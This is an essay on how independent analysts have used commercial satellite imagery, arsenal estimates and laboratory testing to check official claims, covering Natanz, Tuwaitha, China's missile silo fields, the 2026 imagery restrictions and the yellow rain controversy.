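Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, went to Iran on 21 and 22 February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that during his visit Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time. One was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, and the other was the large underground plant. The declaration confirmed the Institute's account of the site's purpose, not the opposition group's.

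Building the plants in secret was not itself a breach, because the arrangements then in force required Iran to send the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The breaches the IAEA found concerned 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported. The agency learned of this import, which no satellite picture could have shown, by repeatedly questioning the country that had supplied the compounds.

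The Institute's pictures did not cause the visit. ElBaradei had asked Iran's vice president about Natanz in September 2002, after the press reports, and they had agreed on a visit that autumn. Iran postponed it and then cancelled a December date. When the Institute published the pictures, it wrote that the visit was already expected in February.

The US government had known about the site for longer. Lewis assembled the evidence in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded. He relied mainly on Mark Hibbs, who reported in the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel* in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on reconnaissance pictures and records of Iran's purchases. About six months before Hibbs's report, the Americans had given the IAEA the site's coordinates, and IAEA staff had examined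 commercial pictures of it.

Lewis thinks someone then leaked the information to the opposition group, which got the details wrong. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, many people believe Israeli intelligence was the source. Neither account is proven, and Lewis expects a firm answer only when governments declassify their files.

The Institute did correct the public record. Lewis credits Corey Hinderstein with being the first to identify Natanz publicly as a centrifuge plant, when she spoke on CNN. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Increases Pressure On Iran Over Nuclear Inspections* (2003) notes that the US State Department also gave details of both sites that December. American officials did not want to reveal how they knew about Natanz, so a picture that anyone could buy was probably useful to them. If some of the Institute's confidential sources were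 officials, it was partly passing on a government's suspicions, although it checked them against evidence that others could examine.

The affair as a whole led Iran to agree, on 26 February 2003, to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. The Institute deserves only a small share of the credit, because the IAEA was already pressing Iran about the site.

### The "industrial shed" of 2020

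On 2 July 2020 Iran's Atomic Energy Organization announced an "incident" at Natanz involving an "industrial shed" under construction, and released a photograph. *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (Zegart 2023), a briefing for advisers to the US energy secretary, contrasts that photograph with the Institute's overhead pictures, which gave a very different impression.

The next day the Institute identified the building as a new plant for assembling advanced centrifuges. It already knew the building's purpose because it had written about the workshop in 2018. An Iranian spokesman admitted significant damage on 5 July, and on 8 July the Institute reported that the damage was far worse than earlier accounts had suggested. The pictures were more useful here than in 2002 because the public could use them to check an official statement within days.

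### New buildings at Tuwaitha

Tuwaitha, southeast of Baghdad, was the main centre of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002, as the US government was arguing for an invasion of Iraq, John Pike's new organisation, GlobalSecurity.org, published a DigitalGlobe picture of the site taken on 18 August. Its web page *Tuwaitha Nuclear Center* identifies two new structures, of 12,000 and 16,800 square feet. Their combined area was about a twelfth of that of one underground hall at Natanz.

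The page described the construction as "not intrinsically sinister" but raised the question of why Iraq would build anything at a place with such a history. The new structures at Tuwaitha could have been almost anything and were suspicious because of the site's past, whereas the buildings at Natanz were themselves unusual. IAEA officials warned at the time that satellite pictures could not show whether Iraq had restarted a weapons programme.

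Iraq's foreign ministry held up the picture at a press conference and denied that the site had a military purpose. It also took Western journalists on a guided tour of parts of the site. Brown, who worked for GlobalSecurity.org, writes in *Spy Photos That Made History* that this was the first time a non-governmental group had used commercial pictures to influence a country suspected of illegally seeking such weapons. The influence was modest, since Iraq gave only an official reply and a tour on its own terms. The tour proved little about the buildings that the journalists did not see.

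After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not revived it. GlobalSecurity.org had not said otherwise, but it had published an ambiguous picture with a leading question at a time when many readers were ready to assume the worst.

GlobalSecurity.org labelled the buildings at Tuwaitha using a 1999 Institute report co-written by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi defector who had been a consultant at the Institute. In September 2002 Albright apologised for having recommended Hamza, who he now believed was "deliberately distorting" both his credentials and his account of Iraq's nuclear abilities. The Institute had misjudged Hamza, yet three months later it published its correct judgement on Natanz, so its reputation was not a reliable guide to any single claim.

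### Pictures that removed suspicion

In the late 2000s, defectors and opposition groups from Myanmar said the country's military government was building secret nuclear sites with North Korean help. Some analysts followed up on these reports, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) posted a possible location for a reactor, based partly on satellite pictures.

The Institute (2009) examined ground photographs of the supposed tunnels and found that at least one "tunnel entrance" was a dam penstock, the pipe that carries water to the turbines. Others were real tunnels or storage rooms, but probably not nuclear plants. In *Exploring Claims about Secret Nuclear Sites in Myanmar* (2010), the Institute rejected several more claims and complained that many accusers had given too little detail for anyone to check a site from above. It also warned against making too much of these findings, because Myanmar's dealings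 with North Korea still gave grounds for suspicion. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, quotes the Institute as saying that the evidence did not make "a compelling case" that the country was building secret reactors.

Lewis describes a clearer result in Syria. A former IAEA official told the Associated Press that a factory at Hasaka was a centrifuge plant of the type the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had supplied to Libya. Independent analysts matched the satellite picture to online photographs of a textile factory that East German engineers had built in the early 1980s, long before Khan had any contact with Syria. A German reporter later found and interviewed the engineer in charge.

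In 2015 the group that had named Natanz accused Iran of enriching uranium under a site in Tehran belonging to a company called Matiran, and presented a photograph of a heavy door as evidence. Lewis and his colleagues found no excavation, ventilation structures or substation in satellite pictures from 2004 to 2008, when Iran had supposedly built the plant. The door photograph came from a safe manufacturer, and the full version showed windows, which meant the door was not underground. They traced it to what was probably the manufacturer's warehouse. Lewis does not claim that the satellite pictures alone disproved the accusation, but the absence of digging is strong evidence against it, because such a large excavation would be hard to hide for four years.

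Satellite pictures can also support the claims of people with little power against a government. Villagers in Myanmar told a local newspaper that the authorities had razed their village to build an arms factory. The government denied it and arrested the journalists. Lewis and his colleagues bought pictures that showed the factory where the houses had been.

### Criticism of open-source nuclear analysis

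Zegart worries most about errors. Intelligence agencies require formal review before a report goes out, while private analysts review each other's work only informally and by choice. A mistake can spread quickly and take up officials' time. Even a correct report may do harm if the other side learns from it what to hide, or if it makes a crisis harder to manage by forcing leaders to respond in public.

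Analysts can reply that governments working in secret have also made serious errors. Al-Sayed and colleagues trace some of the field's growth to the unfounded American and British claims about Iraq, which led more private analysts to want to be able to challenge official accusations. Anyone could buy the Hasaka picture, so outsiders could correct a former inspector. This answers the objection about error fairly well, provided somebody checks and the correction reaches the people who saw the first report.

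Another objection is that analysts treat hiding something as a sign of guilt and openness as a sign of innocence. Al-Sayed and colleagues, drawing on a study by Lawrence, call this a "clandestineness" narrative. It usually starts with a specific tip or a government's concern about a rival country. An analyst buys pictures and publishes an interpretation, the press reports it, and politicians call for an investigation, which raises more questions. Tuwaitha fits this description well. Natanz fits it only partly because, although Iran did not yet have to declare the site, the suspected enrichment plant was real.

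The last objection, that governments use private analysts, is the hardest to answer. A government can choose which suspicions to leak and leave out the evidence against them. Publishing the pictures lets others test a claim about one site, but it doesn't reveal which sites nobody mentioned. Albright and Hinderstein at least disclosed that they had confidential sources, so readers knew their case did not rest on the pictures alone.

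### Dependence on companies and governments

An American company needs a government licence to operate an imaging satellite. In a crisis, the government can use the licence to order the company to stop taking or selling pictures, a power known as shutter control. It can also restrict access less forcefully by buying the pictures. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, it bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of the country.

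After American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war on 28 February 2026, the American firm Planet Labs delayed its high-resolution pictures of the region, first by 96 hours, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported, and then by two weeks. A company spokesperson said that this was "Planet's decision" and that no government had required it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April the company told customers that it would withhold pictures of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely to comply with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The hold applied retroactively from 9 March, according to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*.

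Vantor, the other large American supplier, had also restricted access to its pictures, citing its own policies. The US government is the largest customer of these companies, so it may seldom need to order them to restrict images. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises an article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, who found that the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet began to restore some access in the summer.

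Officials feared that Iran was using commercial satellite pictures to target American troops, a serious concern because a picture a few hours old can help an attacker. But early in the war, journalists had used such pictures to document damage to civilian sites and to show that American bases had suffered more damage than the Trump administration had acknowledged. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked, because Chinese and other suppliers soon offered pictures of the same places. If he was right, the restrictions hindered watchdogs more than Iran. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate the satellite companies that work with the government.

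The restrictions came when private pictures of Iran's nuclear sites were unusually useful, because IAEA inspectors had been unable to enter the sites bombed in June 2025. For months, private analysts could not get new pictures from the two main American suppliers in the usual way. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that the US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, testified on 18 March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium. New pictures might have shown digging, repairs or trucks at the entrances to Natanz, but not whether centrifuges were spinning underground there.

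## Estimates of nuclear arsenals and China's missile silos

A correct judgement about one site, such as the Institute's about Natanz, could be luck. When a group publishes the same kind of estimate for decades, others can check its record against firmer evidence that comes out later. NRDC began publishing estimates of nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, and analysts at the Federation of American Scientists continue the work. Official figures later showed that the outsiders had been very accurate about the size of the American stockpile but much less accurate about Soviet testing. In 2021 the Federation helped to expose three fields of missile silos in China, and politicians who wanted more American nuclear weapons quickly cited the finding.

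### How the Nuclear Notebook makes an estimate

In 1984 NRDC's Thomas Cochran and William Arkin published an estimate of the American arsenal, whose size was secret. Officials "called us over and wanted to know where we got the numbers", Cochran recalled, according to the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supported his work for more than twenty years. In May 1987 NRDC started a regular column of such estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The column is now the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Nuclear Notebook*, which appears every two months, usually covers one country's arsenal and is free to read. Foundations and individual donors fund it.

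The analysts begin with what a government publishes. Budget documents show which weapons it is buying or retiring, and arms treaties have yielded some data about Russia's forces. China publishes much less. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024) describes working from military videos, parades, translated strategy documents and satellite pictures. China's missile units follow fairly standard patterns, so if analysts know that one type of brigade has twelve launchers, they can find the brigades' bases and multiply. To estimate the number of warheads, they also have to assume how many each missile carries and how many are in storage.

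Official statements helped outsiders estimate the size of the US stockpile. In 2004 the government announced that it would cut its 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and in December 2007 it announced that it had finished. Anyone with a good estimate for 2001 could therefore work out roughly what remained, but an error in that estimate would carry through to every later year.

### The American stockpile

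On 3 May 2010, the Pentagon disclosed that it had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. Norris and Kristensen called the disclosure unprecedented in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* (2010). The U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) also gave the peak, 31,255 warheads in 1967. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the team's February 2009 estimate was only 87 warheads off, an error of less than 2 percent. The stockpile was shrinking, so some of the difference may reflect the seven months between the two dates.

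The government also released the figure for 2001, which was 10,526. Half of that is 5,263, so analysts with a good starting figure could get close to the answer from the official hints. Getting that starting figure was hard while it was still secret.

Kristensen estimated that the United States had close to 9,600 assembled warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The official stockpile figure excluded the retired warheads, so the disclosure left nearly half of the team's estimate unchecked.

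### The list of Soviet tests

In 1986, the year NRDC put its seismic stations in Kazakhstan, three of its analysts, Sands, Norris and Cochran, tried to list every Soviet nuclear explosion. *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* combined American announcements, declassified intelligence reports, earthquake bulletins and lists from the Swedish and French defence establishments. They counted 603 explosions, although for 34 of these they had only other institutions' totals, without dates. They called the list preliminary and asked readers for corrections.

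Russia's atomic energy and defence ministries published their own list in 1996. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* reproduces it, which makes a comparison possible:

| | NRDC's list, 1986 | Russia's list, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to the end of 1985 | 603 | 668 |
| Tests to the end of 1962 | 184 | 221 |
| Tests on Novaya Zemlya to the end of 1962 | 86 | 91 |
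| Explosions for civilian purposes to the end of 1985 | 110 | 116 |
| Total yield to the end of 1985 | over 500 megatons | about 283 megatons |

NRDC had missed about one Soviet test in ten. More than half of these took place before 1963, when the Soviet Union still tested in the atmosphere. The analysts did well on Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site where the largest bombs were tested. But they could place only 26 tests from those years at Semipalatinsk, where Russia later listed 116 in the atmosphere alone. Some of the later omissions were probably unavoidable, because the Russian list includes safety trials that released less energy than a ton of explosive.

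Outsiders also had little hope of counting individual bombs. Russia counts devices fired near each other and within a tenth of a second as one test, and a fifth of its tests involved more than one device. The 715 tests it lists up to 1990 used 969 devices.

The error in yield was much larger. NRDC's total was at least 75 percent too high, and most of the excess came from 1961 and 1962, for which its figures imply about 400 megatons, compared with 220 in Russia's. NRDC estimated 200 megatons for two months in autumn 1961, while Russia's figure for the whole year is about 86. The Russian list is a government's own account and may contain mistakes, but it is hard to see why officials would have left out so much yield while admitting to 65 more tests.

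### Arsenals that nobody has checked

Britain and France have published ceilings for their arsenals. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have never released a total that could confirm or refute the Notebook's estimates. The Notebook's record on the American stockpile is only modest evidence that these other estimates are right, because the analysts have far less information to work from. They also rely partly on what Western intelligence agencies have said, so agreement with those agencies is not an independent check.

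Bugos and Masterson (2021) noted in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's stockpile at 350 warheads in mid-2021, while the Pentagon's most recent report at the time put it in the low 200s. There is no official Chinese figure to show which estimate was closer.

Outsiders have also made much larger errors. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist teaching at Georgetown University, had students study a Chinese military tunnel system using satellite pictures, blogs, military journals and a television drama. They concluded that the tunnels were probably hiding 3,000 nuclear weapons, though the length of a tunnel is poor evidence for the number of warheads inside. Stanford FSI's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft* says this was about ten times other estimates. Even after years of rapid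 growth in China's arsenal, the Pentagon's estimate for 2024 was in the low 600s.

### Domes in the desert

In 2019 Kristensen reported new silos at Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia. Builders covered each silo with a shelter while they worked, and by early 2021 these shelters were large inflatable domes. Decker Eveleth, a college student with a fellowship at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center in California, looked for similar shelters elsewhere. Jeffrey Lewis, who worked with Eveleth, told the institute's Cipriani that they had thought there might be silos but found "many more than either of us expected."

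Eveleth used pictures from Planet, whose satellites photographed the area almost daily at about three metres per pixel. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, explain that sharper pictures would not have worked for the search, because each covers only about 30 square miles and the field near Yumen, in Gansu province, covers about 700. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, one of the shafts at Jilantai was six metres wide, or two pixels in Planet's pictures. A typical dome has an area of 4,125 square metres and would fill about 450 pixels. The domes kept fresh concrete from freezing and hid the details of the silos, but made the sites much easier to find.

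Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 silos, each about three kilometres from the next. Trenches connected groups of ten to what may be launch control centres. The two first said work began after February 2021, but older pictures showed it had started in March 2020, so construction had gone on for more than a year before any private analyst reported it.

The Washington Post broke the story on 30 June 2021. On 26 July the Federation's Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen reported a second field of about 110 silos near Hami, in Xinjiang. The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* (2021) describes 14 domes and 19 cleared plots there, and the analysts inferred the rest from the site's grid layout. In August a researcher at a US Air Force institute used European satellite pictures to find a third field near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia. By September Kristensen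 and Korda (2021) put the total, including smaller sites, at nearly 300 new silos. China previously had about 20 working silos for intercontinental missiles.

Chinese state media suggested that the sites might be a wind farm. The Federation of American Scientists compared them with Chinese wind farms that had similar spacing, and sharper images showed that the wind farms' structures were much smaller and quite different. By late 2021 builders had removed more than 40 shelters, revealing what looked like silo hatches and roads with turns wide enough for missile trucks. The analysts still used the words "suspected" and "apparent" throughout, and warned themselves against confirmation bias.

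### What Washington and Beijing said

US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, posted a link to the New York Times story on Hami and wrote, "The public has discovered what we have been saying all along," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation. In August, the command's head, Admiral Charles Richard, urged private analysts to keep looking and joked, "I usually have to pay someone to do that," according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*.

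Beijing has still not acknowledged the build-up. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that a November 2025 government white paper neither admitted nor explained it. The Pentagon has confirmed the finding in increasing detail. In December 2025 it first published the location and layout of the three fields, which have room for 320 missiles (The Washington Times, 2025).

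The outsiders' count has held up well, but their guess about which missile the silos were for has not. Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were probably for the new DF-41, whereas the Pentagon reported that China had likely loaded more than 100 of them with older DF-31-class missiles. Lewis also leaned strongly towards a "shell game", in which China would move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them. Kristensen and Korda doubted this, reasoning that one large field would have been enough. About a third of the silos have reportedly been loaded, so either view could still be right.

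The public cannot check the Pentagon's claim that missiles have been loaded into the silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that the Federation's team regularly monitors the silo fields and has not found enough evidence in satellite pictures to corroborate it. Korda acknowledges that the Pentagon may be relying on informants or intercepted communications. Satellite pictures also could not show whether the silos worked. US intelligence reportedly found that corruption had left some with faulty lids, and the Pentagon mentioned the lid malfunctions in its 2025 report.

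### An argument for more weapons

The Federation and the Middlebury analysts wanted restraint. Responsible Statecraft (2021) quoted Lewis as saying that China and the United States were "stumbling into an arms race" driven largely by American spending and missile defences. But Bugos and Masterson found that Republicans in Congress cited the silos as a reason to modernise American nuclear forces faster. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused American institutes of hyping the silos to give Washington "more reason" to upgrade its arsenal, as Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say* reported.

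The accusation has some merit. Pentagon officials had warned since 2019 that China would at least double its stockpile, but they had published little evidence and some critics doubted them. The War Zone observed that the silos seemed to have changed some of these critics' minds. The evidence was hard to dismiss as Pentagon propaganda because the analysts who found it opposed an American build-up. Their reputation for independence made their work more useful to supporters of a build-up. Strategic Command also got its case made in public without revealing any of its own intelligence.

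It is less clear that they changed American policy. The government already knew about the expansion, and an Air Force institute found the third field within weeks, so the silos would probably have become public anyway. The main push in Congress came later, from an official count that Strategic Command reported early in 2023, which put China ahead of the United States in land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. Four lawmakers responded that deterring Russia and China "will have to mean higher numbers and new capabilities."

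The Federation of American Scientists used its pictures to dispute the official count of more than 450 Chinese launchers. In *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States*, its analysts reported examining every silo in the three fields. At the count's cutoff date of October 2022, many silos at Yumen were still under construction and none at Ordos was complete, yet the official total could be reached only by including nearly all of them. The analysts also noted that even 1,500 Chinese warheads, the Pentagon's projection for 2035, would be far fewer than America's 3,700. Lawmakers had already made their case by then, but people who doubted it now had public evidence to cite.

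Keeping quiet about the silos would have been a poor alternative, because a group that published only the findings that suited its politics would soon lose the credibility that let it challenge the launcher count. The analysts had hoped that the discovery would lead to talks. The United States and China held an arms control consultation in November 2023, though there is no evidence that the silos caused it. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon reported that Beijing had "no appetite" for more comprehensive discussions.

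### Less to work from

The Federation's figures have become a standard reference. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), a summary of the Pentagon's latest report on China, took its American and Russian totals of about 3,700 and 4,300 warheads from the Federation. The estimates also bear on a current political argument about how fast China is catching up. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026), which warns about China's build-up, quotes President Trump telling American generals and admirals in a 2025 speech that China would be equal in nuclear weapons in five years. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, which Korda notes would still leave it several thousand short of either the United States or Russia.

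Governments are giving analysts less material. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*, nearly every nuclear-armed state is hiding more of its programme, most noticeably those that used to be the most open. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China also had less detail than earlier ones and left out missile submarines, though Korda attributes this to a format change that limited the report to new information.

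In *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, Korda argues that such ambiguity encourages rivals to assume the worst. The concern is plausible, since China could have supplied the information missing from the inflated tunnel estimate of 2011 by publishing a single number. In July 2025 the Federation trained more than two dozen new analysts in Washington, partly because the work can take years to learn. More analysts can make up for some of the lost information, but only governments can release the official totals that would show whether the estimates are right.

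## The yellow rain accusation and the scientists who disputed it

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He blamed forces backed by the Soviet Union. University scientists tested the claim and showed that the supposed weapon, a yellow substance that witnesses said fell like rain, was the droppings of wild honeybees, but the United States never withdrew the charge.

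### The evidence for the charge

Haig sent Congress a detailed report in March 1982, and his successor, George Shultz, sent another that November. The reports listed about 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and June 1982, nearly two-thirds of them in Laos and most of the rest in Cambodia. They identified the poisons as trichothecenes, which certain moulds produce. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of such poisons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possessing them as weapons.

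Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, go through the official evidence, which had three main parts:

- **Testimony.** Most witnesses were Hmong, a highland people. The CIA had armed many of them against the Laotian communists, and tens of thousands later fled to Thailand. In June 1979 American officials interviewed 22 refugees who told of chemical attacks, and 19 described a yellowish agent. Army specialists completed 38 more interviews that October. Khmer Rouge soldiers from Cambodia told similar stories.
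- **Samples.** Refugees and soldiers handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimetres wide, or powder scraped from such spots.
- **Chemical analyses.** A University of Minnesota laboratory reported trichothecenes in five environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. A Rutgers University laboratory found them in a yellow powder that ABC News had obtained.

The charge about Afghanistan relied partly on traces of toxin on a Soviet gas mask obtained near Kabul.

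When Haig made the accusation, the trichothecene evidence was one unconfirmed analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. In *Yellow Rain*, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) reconstructed the decision from declassified memoranda. On 31 August 1981 the State Department asked Army medical intelligence to prepare the finding for release. Its analysts thought this "ill-advised" without further tests. Three days later a senior official advised Haig to keep the finding from the press for the moment, to preserve a strategy for "securing the maximum impact". An embassy doctor, Henry Wilde, had already examined patients from the incidents the sample came from and attributed their illness to malaria, other natural disease and possibly battle fatigue.

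### Pollen in the yellow spots

American laboratories had held yellow samples since 1979 without identifying their main ingredient. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British government's chemical defence laboratory, put one under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one.

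In November 1982, the US government disclosed that yellow rain samples contained pollen and said the pollen served a military purpose. Sharon Watson, an Army intelligence analyst, said the wet agent would poison people through the skin and that, once it dried, the pollen would carry toxin into their lungs. She called it a "very clever mixture". But the dried samples did not tend to disperse as dust.

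Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, obtained samples from Australian and Canadian government scientists and took them to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution. By April 1983 she had found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. A factory-made agent should have been more uniform.

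That month Meselson and a colleague brought together 35 government and university experts, including officials who defended the accusation. A botanist there suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand. From the description of the yellow rain, Seeley recognised it as bee droppings.

*Origin of Yellow Rain* (Ashton, Meselson, Robinson and colleagues, 1983) compared 43 droppings of an Asian honeybee with 25 spots from an alleged attack. The droppings averaged 3.3 millimetres across and the spots 3.2, and both contained fungal threads and occasional bee hairs. Later work showed that the pollen grains in the yellow samples were empty husks, as pollen is after a bee digests it.

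Entomologists did not know whether tropical Asian honeybees defecated in groups, so it was still unclear whether bees could produce anything like rain. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and the Thai bee expert Pongthep Akratanakul went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched large numbers of bees leave their nests, fly too high to be easily seen and cover an acre or more with spots of faeces. A newspaper report, *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*, describes a five-minute shower that left about 200 spots per square metre and hit Meselson on the forehead. The next month an American government team saw similar showers, including one that fell on the team's doctor.

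Some villagers in China's Jiangsu province had made the same mistake in 1976, when they thought yellow showers were poison from aircraft. Scientists from Nanjing University identified the showers as bee droppings and published the result in 1977, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

### Results that other laboratories could not repeat

The bee explanation could account for the spots but not for the reported toxins. Ashton and colleagues pointed out that analysts had reported trichothecenes in six of 63 environmental samples from alleged attack sites and in none of 16 control samples from elsewhere. This difference was too weak to show that the toxins were more common at the alleged attack sites, because if they had been equally common everywhere, all six positives would still have come from those sites about one time in four.

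The most important sample was C-168-81, a pollen-rich yellow material that a plane had supposedly sprayed near Phu Bia mountain in Laos on 13 March 1981. The Minnesota laboratory reported 143 parts per million of T-2, a trichothecene, and 27 of another, its highest readings for any alleged attack. The US Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory and Porton Down each tested a portion and found neither toxin, though their methods should have detected a few parts per million.

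The Army laboratory eventually tested 251 environmental samples without finding trichothecenes. Porton found none in about 50 environmental and 20 biomedical samples, and the Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. The British government did not announce Porton's results until May 1986. Before then, some American officials had claimed that Britain was withholding confirmation of the charge to protect its relations with Moscow.

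Meselson and Robinson suspect that the samples were contaminated in the Minnesota laboratory. Its scientists had published more than twenty papers in four years on their work with larger amounts of trichothecenes, and tiny residues on glassware can produce a false positive. Army intelligence argued instead that the toxins had decomposed before the other laboratories tested for them. But pure T-2, one of the toxins, is stable, and nobody seems to have shown that it breaks down in samples stored as these were.

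T-2 disappears quickly from the body. In Army experiments on monkeys, its main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours. Refugees usually gave blood weeks after an alleged attack, so any toxin in their blood had probably come from something more recent, such as mouldy food.

An Army intelligence report of April 1987 listed 146 people whose blood or urine the Minnesota laboratory had tested as controls. Of these, 24 tested positive, and the report concluded that such samples could not serve as evidence of toxin warfare. The positive rate was higher among alleged victims, at nearly 40 percent of about 80 samples in the laboratory's 1983 paper. But that figure counts samples rather than people, and the early controls were apparently healthy people whose diets had not been matched to those of the alleged victims.

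The critics changed their explanation over time. In 1983 they thought the toxins were probably natural. Canadian investigators later supported this possibility when they found trichothecenes in the blood of five people in Thailand who had been nowhere near an alleged attack. But government laboratories kept finding no toxins in the samples from alleged attacks, which made laboratory error seem a more likely explanation for the high readings. The critics never established which explanation applied to each sample.

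The reported concentrations also looked too low for a weapon. Meselson and Robinson note that inhaled T-2 is about as lethal as phosgene, a gas used in the First World War. According to military tables, it takes at least 7 grams of phosgene per square metre to injure or kill 30 percent of the people in a target area. At the reported 143 parts per million, 7 grams of toxin would require about 49 kilograms of yellow material per square metre. Rain could have washed some toxin away before anyone collected the sample, but the gap is very large.

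### Asking the witnesses again

The Army's interviewers in 1979 had spoken only to people their interpreters selected as eyewitnesses. Their questionnaire began with a question about the person's health "prior to this incident", which assumed that an incident had occurred. In *Epidemic Field Investigation*, the physician Peter Barss recommends what epidemiologists do in an ordinary outbreak: define what counts as a case, interview people who did not fall ill as well as those who did, and compare how often each group was exposed.

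A joint Defense and State Department team began more careful interviews in Thailand in November 1983. One man had claimed to have seen attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have seen them while fighting in a distant jungle, he said he had heard about them from others. Most of the alleged attacks in Laos were around the mountain Phu Bia, but a former resistance leader who had lived there for eight years said he had never seen one. Three family groups from neighbouring houses could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months, whereas earlier interviews had often recorded the exact day.

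Haig's report claimed that the victims shared symptoms typical of trichothecene poisoning. Robinson and colleagues checked the interviews and found those symptoms together in only 5 of 217.

In November 1985 the team reported to Washington that information about yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this, but Meselson and others obtained the telegrams under the Freedom of Information Act, and they are now online in the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain Telegrams*. Before publishing the 2008 chapter, Meselson had a draft sent to members of the team to check for errors, according to an email to two of them (Cunnion 2007, *The Yellow Rain*).

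The released telegrams also weakened the account of a Lao pilot, a defector who said he had fired rockets whose smoke he "surmised" was poison. An American Air Force pilot who questioned him again thought the rockets probably contained no chemical agent and may have scattered small metal darts. Refugees brought out many samples of the yellow spots, but investigators never recovered an authenticated chemical munition.

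Government employees did much of this work, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. The outsiders contributed the bee explanation and made the negative results public. They depended on officials for many of their samples and later on a law that forced agencies to release documents.

### The government's reply

The Reagan administration repeated the charge in its 1987 report on Soviet treaty violations. Two years later Robert Foord, the CIA's director of scientific and weapons research, defended it in a classified memorandum, *CBW in Southeast Asia ("Yellow Rain")*, which the agency released in 2015. He wrote that trichothecenes were only one of several agents in use and that intelligence from many sources supported the wider finding.

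Foord's best point was that the original leaf and stem from Cambodia had no yellow spots, so bees could not explain the toxins on them. Mould might explain them, since a note with the sample recorded "mold and other biological growth". Foord also claimed that many spots contained man-made chemicals. The Rutgers chemist Joseph Rosen had reported signs of one, polyethylene glycol, in the ABC sample. Contamination was a reasonable explanation, though nobody could prove it. Manufacturers use polyethylene glycol in paper, rubber, plastics and detergents, and the sample had passed from a Hmong soldier through several other people and been moved between vials before Rosen received it.

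He also wrote that the human controls had "all been negative", but the Army intelligence report had contradicted this two years earlier. Foord conceded that most positive results came from one laboratory, and said there had been no money for duplicate analysis.

Chester Mirocha, who led the Minnesota work, called his evidence "unequivocal". In a 1986 letter to Scientific American, Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and Guillemin replied that the word should be kept for results that have been confirmed by an independent laboratory, that include fully disclosed controls tested at the same time, and that come from samples nobody could have contaminated. They argued that the Minnesota results met none of these conditions.

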